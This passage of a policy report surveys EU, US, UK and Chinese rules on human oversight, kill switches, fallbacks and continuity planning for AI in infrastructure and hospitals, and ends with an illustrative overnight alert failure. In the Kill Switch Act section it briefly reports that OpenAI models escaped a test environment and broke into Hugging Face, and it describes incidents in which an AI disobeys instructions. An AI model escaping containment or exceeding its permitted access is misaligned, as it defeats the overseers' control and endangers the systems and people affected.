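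Providers and deployers that breach these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Each country decides to what extent it fines its own public bodies. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 also introduced criminal penalties for failing to adopt the technical safeguards or human oversight required for high-risk AI.

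### Which failures are serious incidents?

Under the consolidated Act published by Osborne Clarke, an AI system's malfunction is a serious incident if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. A malfunction that causes "a serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure is also a serious incident.

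The Act does not define "irreversible", which is a strict requirement. If an AI fault cut off a city's water for ten hours and engineers then fully restored it, the disruption would be serious but arguably not irreversible. The incident would still be reportable if a patient died as a result or a burst main destroyed homes. A dangerous error that an operator caught in time would not be reportable, because no harm followed, so regulators may learn little from near misses.

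Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider must report an irreversible infrastructure disruption immediately, and no later than two days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. A deployer that discovers an incident must inform the provider first, then the authorities. A provider that already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law must report only fundamental-rights breaches under the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, but the article covers only high-risk systems. The rules that make infrastructure AI high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so providers will probably begin reporting incidents involving these systems then.

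### When do the duties begin?

The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, sixteen months later than originally planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products, twelve months later. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready.

If a system was on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Legal 500, this is assessed per type and model, so later copies of an unchanged product may also be exempt. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A private utility has no such deadline and could run an unchanged 2027 controller indefinitely. It is less clear which rule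 applies to a water company that a city owns but runs as a separate business.

The European Union blames the delay on the late standards and the slow creation of the national authorities and assessment bodies that the Act relies on. The Commission had also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on classification. More than 110 EU-based businesses were among the groups lobbying for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

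The digital rights association EDRi urged lawmakers to reject the changes. Its *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) argues that companies can now deploy potentially harmful systems for longer without safeguards, that the EU carried out no proper impact assessment, and that reopening a law before it applies rewards lobbying. EDRi also objects to moving machinery out of the Act's general framework, because it fears that companies will present systems that affect workers as mere optimisation or quality control.

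EDRi's objection to the delay is strong when applied to infrastructure, especially since private systems that remain unchanged may never have to comply. But the original timetable would have required providers to prove compliance without the standards meant to show them how. The worry about optimisation is more convincing as a concern about workers' rights than about physical danger, because step 4 of the test covers any optimiser whose failure would endanger health and safety.

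### Are the guidelines and standards ready?

The classification guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026. The compliance-software company Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission extended its consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The May draft predates the final text of the Digital Omnibus, so its treatment of safety components may change. The final guidelines will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach.

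Harmonised standards are further behind. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) records that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, had appeared by October 2026. It covers quality management, which Article 17 requires. It became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

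EN 18286 helps a provider organise its procedures, but it does not give the presumption of compliance for human oversight or robustness. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has requested standards on both, which are still being developed. Until they are ready, a provider has no official specification for a good stop function or an adequate backup. CADE Project's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission is drafting interim guidance in case the standards miss the 2027 deadline too.

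On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness from the bodies that develop these AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Continuity duties that apply with or without AI

NIS2 and the CER Directive require continuity planning, and their duties apply whether or not an AI system is high-risk. Both are directives, so they bind operators through each country's national law.

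NIS2 applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health, water and digital infrastructure. It also covers every operator identified as critical under the CER Directive, whatever its size. Article 21 requires these organisations to manage risks to the computer systems they use, with measures that include crisis management and business continuity, "such as backup management and disaster recovery". They must also consider the security of their direct suppliers, which can include a company that provides AI over the internet. The measures must be proportionate, so a hospital would need stronger arrangements for software that sorts urgent scans than for a tool that drafts newsletters.

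NIS2 covers accidents as well as attacks. A faulty update like CrowdStrike's would qualify as an incident because it made systems unavailable. The directive applies less clearly when a model stays online but grows less accurate, since the system and its data may not have been compromised. An organisation must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. These rules may change. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that EU governments have agreed a negotiating position on simplifying cyber reporting.

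The CER Directive covers non-cyber threats to essential services, such as floods, sabotage and pandemics, and NIS2 covers cybersecurity. Article 13 of the CER Directive requires critical operators to take measures to prevent, withstand and recover from incidents. They must consider business continuity and alternative supply chains, and set out their measures in a resilience plan. Operators of digital infrastructure are exempt from these duties. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical operators, and the duties start ten months after each operator receives notice. An operator identified at the deadline may have until about June 2027 to comply.

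Together, these directives come closer than the AI Act to requiring a fallback. A water company needs a plan to maintain or restore the water supply, even if its AI has a stop button. But neither directive requires a manual alternative for each AI tool or limits how long an outage can last. The operator must judge how much the service depends on the AI, and regulators can challenge that judgement.

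### Must the AI run on the operator's premises?

The AI Act, NIS2 and the CER Directive contain no general rule requiring essential services to run AI on their own equipment, own a copy of the model or be able to operate while disconnected. Article 26 of the AI Act allows for AI hosted elsewhere, since it requires deployers to keep only those logs that are under their control.

An operator can therefore comply while using AI in a distant data centre, if it meets its other duties. A water company might let a cloud service adjust its pumps, but keep simple local controls that take over when the connection fails. If it had no workable alternative to the AI, its own risk assessment could lead it to install a copy on site as one way to meet the continuity duty.

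The Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud and AI suppliers, is still a proposal. NIS2 sets only a minimum level of protection, so a member state could adopt a stricter rule.

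## What do the United States and other countries require?

The United States has no general law like the EU's AI Act. Its rules on AI in essential services are a patchwork of a Montana state law, a White House memorandum that binds federal agencies, and voluntary guidance from NIST. Congress has not passed any of several bills on the subject. Regulators of hospitals, emergency calls and utilities add rules for their own sectors. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that few guardrails have emerged even as AI becomes essential to running the energy grid, transport and communications. It describes this as a repeat of the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and then struggled with the cyber threats that followed.

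None of the general rules requires a private hospital or utility to keep a fallback for its AI. A Montana bill would have required one for critical infrastructure, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced the bill that became Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). The legislature's amended print shows both the original wording and its replacement. The last column of the table describes the enrolled text, which is the version that passed.

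| | As introduced | As enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI system that controls critical infrastructure, wholly or partly | Only "critical" AI, which makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one |
| Human override | Operator must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | Not required |
| Fallback | Operator must have a fallback mechanism and a redundancy plan, so that it can keep working without the AI | Not required |
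| Review and testing | Operator must review its policy every year and test it | Not required |
| Risk management policy | Must include the fallback and redundancy plan | Must be "reasonable" and consider a recognised framework |

The enrolled act sets almost no requirements for the policy's content. The operator has to consider NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an international standard or another recognised framework. (The act cites the standard as "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management.) An operator could therefore consider a fallback, decide against it and still comply, if its policy was reasonable overall. The operator doesn't have to develop the policy until after it deploys the system, and the act sets no deadline. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance.

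The act also does not define "consequential decision", so it is unclear which systems it covers. The term might include an AI controller's decision to open a valve in a water main, or only decisions about people, such as whether to cut off a customer. The act excludes AI intended for narrow procedural tasks or for preparing an assessment that somebody else will use. A utility could argue that its load forecasts are preparatory. The act also excludes chatbots that have an acceptable use policy forbidding unlawful content.

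No agency is responsible for enforcing the policy requirement. The act sets no penalty for ignoring it and does not require operators to send their policies to anyone. After an accident, a court might treat a missing policy as evidence of carelessness, but that would depend on other law.

Most of the act restricts government rather than operators. State and local bodies may limit the private use of computing only if the limits are demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. In the original bill, one such interest was ensuring that people could shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and return it to human control. The enrolled act reduces this to ensuring that the operator develops a policy. A Montana city that wanted to require a manual fallback at its privately owned water company would therefore have less explicit support than under the original bill.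 It could still try, because the list of compelling interests is not exhaustive.

### California and the next round of state laws

Unlike Montana, which regulates infrastructure operators, California has considered shutdown rules for the companies that develop AI. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required AI companies to have kill switches, which shut down their systems in an emergency. On 18 September 2026, he ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and consider such a mechanism, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026).

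More state proposals are likely. Democrats gained six governorships in the November elections, for a total of 30, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may move faster than Congress on technology. But Congress could restrict what states do. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal rules. Montana's policy requirement might survive either version, because it applies to organisations that use AI, not to developers.

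### What must federal agencies do?

Federal agencies have firmer duties under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which the White House budget office, OMB, issued as M-25-21. M-25-21 applies to AI that agencies develop, buy or use, except in national security systems. A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs has to follow it, but a private hospital or a county's 911 centre does not.

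The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, health and safety, critical infrastructure or public safety. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services, traffic control or the medically relevant functions of medical devices, among other uses. An agency can decide that such a use is not high-impact, but an official must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

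Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, with a review by someone who did not help develop it. Afterwards the agency must monitor the system and train the staff who operate it. Three further duties bear directly on reliability:

- **Human oversight.** The agency must ensure oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use. A person need not approve every action. OMB gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that has to act at once to prevent harm.
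- **Fail-safes.** The AI must have an appropriate fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices".
- **Stopping.** If a high-impact use does not comply with the minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function.

These duties concern how the AI stops, and the minimum practices do not require the agency to have another way of doing the work. The agency has a practical reason to prepare a fallback but no explicit instruction to do so, as under Article 26 of the EU's Act. The memorandum's guidance on local control is also mild, advising agencies to consider contract terms that prevent vendor lock-in (dependence on a supplier that is hard to leave).

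Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and moved four others back to development or retired them. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in progress and the independent review was unfinished. A few agencies appeared to have missed the deadline altogether. The duty to stop noncompliant uses has evidently had some effect, although most of the evidence comes from the agencies' own reports.

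Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the requirements if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Each waiver needs a written risk assessment and yearly recertification. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and must normally publish a summary.

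An agency can also avoid the high-impact category by arguing that the AI's output is not the "principal basis" for a decision. The federal personnel office, OPM, interpreted this test for hiring in August 2026. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, human review does not automatically take a system out of the category. Officials have to examine the underlying record independently, and if they merely ratify the AI's output, the use is high-impact. OPM's interpretation covers only hiring, but it would be sensible for a control room too, because an operator who has thirty seconds to accept a recommendation is unlikely to review the evidence independently.

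OPM's memo also confirms that M-25-21 was still in force in late August. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) relied on it again in an AI directive that took effect in September. However, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. DHS requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so the OMB conditions on waivers should still apply to high-impact AI. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center doubts that this will limit waivers much, because a capable official could find a justification for almost any of them.

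### NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure

NIST is preparing guidance that private operators could also use. Its AI Risk Management Framework is a general method for finding and managing AI risks, and a "profile" adapts it to a particular field. On 7 April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. It covers IT, operational technology and industrial control systems.

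The note lists graceful degradation, fail-safe operation and deterministic behaviour among the needs the profile will address. Deterministic behaviour means that the same input always produces the same output, which many AI models do not guarantee. One of the note's examples is an optimisation system that loses functions gradually in bad conditions and alerts human supervisors so they can take additional measures. Another is a robot or vehicle with redundant safety systems and a deterministic controller that brings it to a safe stop.

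So far these are only aims, and the note gives no maximum outage, test procedure or minimum staffing for a fallback. NIST's *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, a project page last updated on the day the note came out, offers the concept note and invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment on the work. It contains no draft profile. NIST's preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, published in December 2025, is a separate document about cybersecurity.

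NIST is not a regulator, so its infrastructure profile will not by itself bind private operators, but it could still influence them. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) observes that customers, investors and regulators tend to regard organisations that follow NIST's cybersecurity guidance as more secure. NIST also wants the profile to help operators tell suppliers what they require, and those requirements could then go into purchase contracts. In Montana, operators might have to consider the profile, because the state's act refers to the latest version of NIST's framework. The existing multinational guidance on AI in operational technology is more detailed but also voluntary.

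### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would let the federal government order an AI company to shut down its system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. The company would also have to offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would have to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to:

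1. stop the system from producing output;
2. cut off all users;
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
4. shut the system down completely.

The Secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include an AI system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by disobeying instructions in a critical infrastructure setting, even if it causes no harm. The response would have to be proportionate. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

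In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava reads the bill as covering the largest developers and the companies that build systems on their models, not ordinary users. On that reading, most hospitals and utilities would have no duties, but they could lose a service they depend on. A utility running its own copy of an open-weight model would be less exposed to that risk.

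### Could an ordered shutdown interrupt essential services?

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that work built around a model could be disrupted overnight if the model became unavailable. He thinks that using a kill switch too aggressively, or without clear standards, could cause economic harm. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to use a kill switch quickly enough to solve problems, and far more likely to misuse it or create new ones.

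The bill would require the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Secretary would also have to consider a graduated system of responses, from slowing the AI down to shutting it off. One of these responses is moving the work that depends on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

That protection is limited. The Secretary would have to consider these points but could still issue rules that require no backup. The section on emergency orders does not repeat these points, though the requirement of a proportionate response might have a similar effect. The company would have to notify users as soon as practicable after receiving an order, so a hospital might learn of the shutdown only when its software stopped. The bill sets no time limit on an order. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the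 order would stay in force during the five days allowed for a reply. The bill gives the hospital no appeal of its own.

Congressman Ted Lieu's main answer to critics of the bill is that going without it would be worse. In Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), he argues that AI companies currently have no legal obligation to be able to shut down their own systems, even though AI is starting to take actions such as controlling transport systems. Moran presents the bill as a way for people to keep control of technology that should keep advancing. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also stresses that companies would have to be able to slow or suspend a system as well as shut it down.

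The sponsors are right that leaving a dangerous system running could also interrupt essential services. An AI that ignored instructions while controlling a power grid might do more damage than its sudden loss. But a fallback is still needed, and the bill leaves that to operators who may not have one. Few organisations seem ready even to stop their own AI. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) in real time.

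Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill, H.R. 9917, was in the House Homeland Security Committee as of 26 November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027; otherwise he would have to introduce it again. It may have a better chance in the next term, because Democrats will control the House and have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post there. Even some supporters of emergency powers may want a more precise bill. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

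### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's main continuity rules for essential services do not mention AI. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure must manage risks to the computer systems on which their services rely. They must also take proportionate measures to prevent incidents and limit their impact, to keep the service running. These duties cover an AI system if the service relies on it. The maximum fine is £17 million. The regulations let operators choose the measures and do not specifically require a human override, a manual fallback or on-premises AI. Like the EU's NIS2 Directive, they apply less clearly to an AI system that keeps running but makes mistakes. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations'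 IT.

China's Cybersecurity Law is more specific about backups. Operators of "critical information infrastructure", which includes important systems in energy, transport, water and public services, must keep disaster-recovery backups of important systems and databases, write emergency plans and hold regular drills. They must also store personal information and important data collected in China inside the country, unless an official security assessment allows a transfer abroad. This makes it harder for a Chinese utility to depend on an AI service hosted overseas, but it can still use a domestic cloud instead of its own equipment. An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 added an article on AI, which commits the state to supporting research and strengthening the monitoring and assessment of risks. That article does not require operators to have a fallback for each AI system, so AI failures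 fall under the general duties on backups, plans and drills.

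## What must a hospital be able to do when its AI fails?

Hospitals in the United States and England must plan for the loss of their computer systems, but most of the rules predate today's AI and do not mention it. The rules require hospitals to protect patient records and have some way to keep running in an emergency. They do not specify which AI tools need a fallback, so each hospital must judge how much its patients depend on each tool.

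The rules also depend on whether the AI is part of a medical device, such as a program that finds bleeds in brain scans; a function of the patient record system, such as an alert that predicts which patients are getting worse; or a general tool, such as a scribe that drafts notes.

### Which rules reach which AI?

Medical-device rules apply mainly to manufacturers. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that qualifies as a device, including some software that supports clinical decisions. According to *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), FDA oversight covers review before sale and some later changes.

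The FDA's fullest advice on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft marked "Not for implementation". Its 67 pages cover how to manage a device throughout its life, including its risks, data and user interface (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The agency has put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its guidance agenda.

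In August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the risk depends on how strongly the software directs a user towards an action, whether it takes the action itself, and the consequences of a wrong output. By that measure, software that changed an insulin dose by itself would be much riskier than a summary that a doctor has time to check. A missing output can also be dangerous if staff are used to waiting for it.

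A device can change after the FDA has authorised it. Under FDA guidance from August 2025, a manufacturer can describe future changes in a "predetermined change control plan" and, if the FDA accepts the plan, make those changes without a new application (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). A hospital may therefore receive a new version that no regulator has separately reviewed. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to require vendors to point out any version change that may affect safety.

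The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to limit, as far as possible, the risks and loss of performance from a single fault in their software. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must approve most software that informs diagnosis or treatment before it goes on sale. The AI Act's high-risk duties are due to apply to AI devices that need this approval from August 2028. How a European hospital carries on without the device depends mainly on its continuity plan under NIS2.

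AI inside a patient record system is harder to classify. A deterioration alert may count as a device if it drives urgent treatment, while a tool that sorts messages probably does not. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to clear up the ambiguity between tools a hospital builds and those it buys. However a tool is classified, the record system as a whole comes under the American rules on patient data and emergency planning.

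Note-drafting tools, or scribes, mostly fall outside the FDA's authority, and Joyce and colleagues observe that some administrative tools may not be federally regulated at all. Britain classifies scribes by their intended purpose. According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, the medicines regulator, MHRA, and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, confirmed in July 2026 that scribes intended to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions are medical devices. Turning on an extra feature, such as treatment suggestions, could therefore mean that a hospital's scribe needs device certification.

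| Where the AI sits | Main US rules | Main rules in England | Left to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device | FDA rules for the manufacturer | Device regulations and NHS clinical safety standards | How to treat patients while the device is out of use |
| Patient record system | Data-protection and emergency-planning rules; FDA rules if the function is a device | NHS clinical safety standards; device regulations if the function is a device | Whether the AI function gets its own fallback |
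| Note drafting | Data-protection rules; usually no FDA review | NHS clinical safety standards; device regulations for some products | How clinicians find time to write notes |

### What American hospitals must plan for

The broadest American duty is to have a contingency plan, which the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal law on health information, requires of hospitals and the companies that handle patient data for them. The plan must include a data backup plan, a disaster recovery plan and an emergency-mode operation plan, according to the federal health department (HHS, 2018).

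Petronella Technology Group's *HIPAA Contingency Plan 45 CFR 164.308(a)(7)* quotes the rule on emergency-mode plans, which requires procedures to continue critical business processes "for protection of the security" of electronic patient data. A hospital could meet this requirement by keeping its records safe during an outage, even if nobody took over monitoring patients when a deterioration alert failed.

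Two other parts of the contingency plan, periodic testing and an analysis of how critical each application is, would be more useful for AI but are only "addressable". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative safeguards* (2021), a hospital must carry out an addressable measure if it is reasonable and appropriate. Otherwise, the hospital must document why it is not, and adopt an equivalent measure if that would be reasonable. A hospital would naturally use the criticality analysis to decide that nurses need the alert back within minutes and that doctors can wait a day for the scribe.

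Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must also meet federal conditions on emergency preparedness. Medicare is the public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, so few hospitals can afford to leave it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires an emergency plan that is based on a risk assessment and addresses continuity of operations, including who can make decisions when the usual managers are absent. ASPR TRACIE's *Hospital (and Transplant Program) Requirements*, from a federal resource centre for health emergencies, adds that the hospital needs a medical documentation system that keeps records available. These conditions come closer than HIPAA to requiring continued care, but they let the hospital decide whether losing an AI tool is an emergency worth planning for.

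A stricter rule has been pending since January 2025, when HHS proposed the *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*. According to Bright Defense's *HIPAA Rule Rewrite Puts Cyber Controls On The Clock*, hospitals would need written procedures to restore critical systems and data within 72 hours of losing them. Suppliers that handle patient data would have to tell the hospital within 24 hours of activating their own contingency plans.

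The department received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. It had planned to finish the rule in May 2026. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the proposal is now a "long-term action". Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) points out that the July 2027 date is only an estimate. The existing rule applies in the meantime.

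Even if HHS adopts the proposal unchanged, its deadlines would do little to protect patients when an overnight alert fails. A patient can deteriorate in an hour, but a hospital could restore the alert on the third day and still meet the deadline. A supplier could also give its notice on time after a whole night of missed warnings.

On 17 September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists its seven elements: governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and training. Continuity of care during an AI outage is not one of the seven, although a hospital could address it under risk assessment. *JAMA*'s *New guidance on responsible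 use of AI* (2026) summarises how hospitals should manage risk, including by testing tools on local data and reducing risks before and after launch.

Yoo, Ratican and colleagues stress in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is non-binding. The Joint Commission has since launched a certification for responsible AI use, but hospitals can choose whether to seek it, according to 24x7 Magazine's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*.

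### England's clinical safety standards

England divides clinical safety work between supplier and hospital. Standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 requires the organisation using the system to assess the risks of local use. Both standards apply to digital products generally, so an AI scribe needs a safety assessment even if it is not a medical device.

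A hospital cannot rely only on the manufacturer's assessment, because a safe product can become unsafe in a particular ward. NHS England's *NIR Clinical Safety Guidance Document DCB0160*, written for a national imaging registry, lists local workflows, training and business continuity arrangements among the risks the hospital has to control. For a deterioration alert, the hospital would record "alert stops without warning" as a hazard, estimate how likely and serious it is, and write down what staff will do. Shahidipour (2026) explains in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* that the hospital can ask the supplier for its safety case, a written argument that the product is safe enough to use.

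Health bodies currently need only "have regard to" these standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, although the imaging registry's guidance calls DCB0160 mandatory. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law to require compliance and to let the duty extend to IT suppliers. Those powers are likely to apply to future versions of the standards, but the current versions date from 2018.

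NHS England held 11 focus groups with suppliers, care providers and safety specialists between January and July 2025. All the groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory but found gaps in them, including in AI governance. They also thought compliance checks were too weak. The review is a reason to expect firmer duties, but it has not yet produced any.

England has more specific advice for scribes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, updated in July 2026, lists system unavailability among the technical risks to assess. It advises hospitals to specify uptime in the contract, such as 99.9%. It also tells them to collect and analyse their own monitoring data, separately from the manufacturer's. Suppliers must meet all the requirements even in a time-limited pilot. In August, Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) reported that HSSIB, England's health safety investigator,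 had opened an investigation about scribes.

### Designing the off switch before launch

Some health systems now decide how to shut off an AI tool before they start using it. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) attributes this approach to Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, an Indiana hospital group, and to other health IT leaders.

Joyce and colleagues describe what such a plan contains, based on a workshop and interviews with health systems, developers and regulators. The team that wants to use a tool sets safety thresholds in advance, such as a maximum error rate. It plans how to pause or disable the tool if it crosses a threshold, and what clinicians will do instead. It also names the person responsible for the final decision. A separate governance team, ideally with no members in common, reviews the plan so that the people most eager to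 launch the tool do not approve their own safeguards.

Duke Health in North Carolina gives every AI tool a clinical owner and a model owner. Staff report problems through the hospital's ordinary safety system, which has a flag for AI. When a report is flagged, a clinician who specialises in reviewing AI and a monitor from the governance team work with the two owners to find the cause. The owners then carry out the remedy. Serious cases go to the leaders of AI governance. Bryan Health concentrates its checks before launch. Five groups, covering clinical care, IT and security, law, quality, and data, have each written a 12-question assessment. Bryan Health is still working out how to oversee tools after launch, when staff may need to switch them off.

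Some triggers should prompt a review of an AI tool rather than a shutdown. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta lets clinical departments govern much of their own AI but sends some cases to higher review. *Emory’s AI chief ready for agents*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the triggers as patient-facing autonomy, agentic behaviour, conflicts of interest and unauthorised use. These often arise before anything has gone wrong. A shutdown needs a more immediate trigger, such as a missing data feed or a run of wrong answers.

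UCHealth in Colorado limits what its AI agents can do. An article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026) reports that UCHealth's administrative agents have an immediate kill switch and no access to ordering. UCHealth starts them in a shadow mode to test their accuracy before giving them autonomy. An agent that cannot order drugs or tests is easier to turn off, because staff don't have to find out which orders it left unfinished.

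Hospital leaders quoted in the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) want oversight groups that can refuse a tool and that meet often enough to keep up with AI. But even a committee that meets weekly cannot stop a faulty alert at midnight, so it has to give someone on duty the authority to do so.

What staff use next depends on what else has failed. Parkview Health has a read-only copy of its patient records for times when the main record system or the hospital network is down. Becker's Hospital Review's *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records* describes a separate cloud service that holds full patient histories, receives updates in near real time and works on smartphones over the mobile network. A hospital network failure would therefore not cut off both the main records and the backup. Clinicians could look up a patient's recent results,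 but they would still have to work out for themselves which patients were getting worse.

### A deterioration alert goes silent overnight

Suppose a hospital has ten wards of 28 patients each. Its record system uses AI to combine vital signs, such as pulse and breathing rate, with laboratory results, and alerts a nurse when a patient seems likely to deteriorate. The times and figures in this example are illustrative.

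At 23:40 a software update breaks the link that carries vital signs to the AI. The AI keeps running, so a check that the server is on finds nothing wrong. Screens still show each patient's last score. Nurses receive no alerts, which is also normal on a quiet night.

Counting alerts would eventually reveal the fault, but not on a single ward. If alerts arrive at random, the chance of receiving none in a period is e^(−m), where m is the number expected. For a ward that averages three alerts in a 12-hour night, m is 1 over four hours and the chance is about 37%, so silence is weak evidence of a fault. For all ten wards over three hours, m is 7.5 and the chance is about 0.06%. Silence would then almost certainly mean a failure, but the hospital would need three hours to detect it. The hospital total would also hide a fault on one ward, much as Optus's national call figures hid its regional failure.

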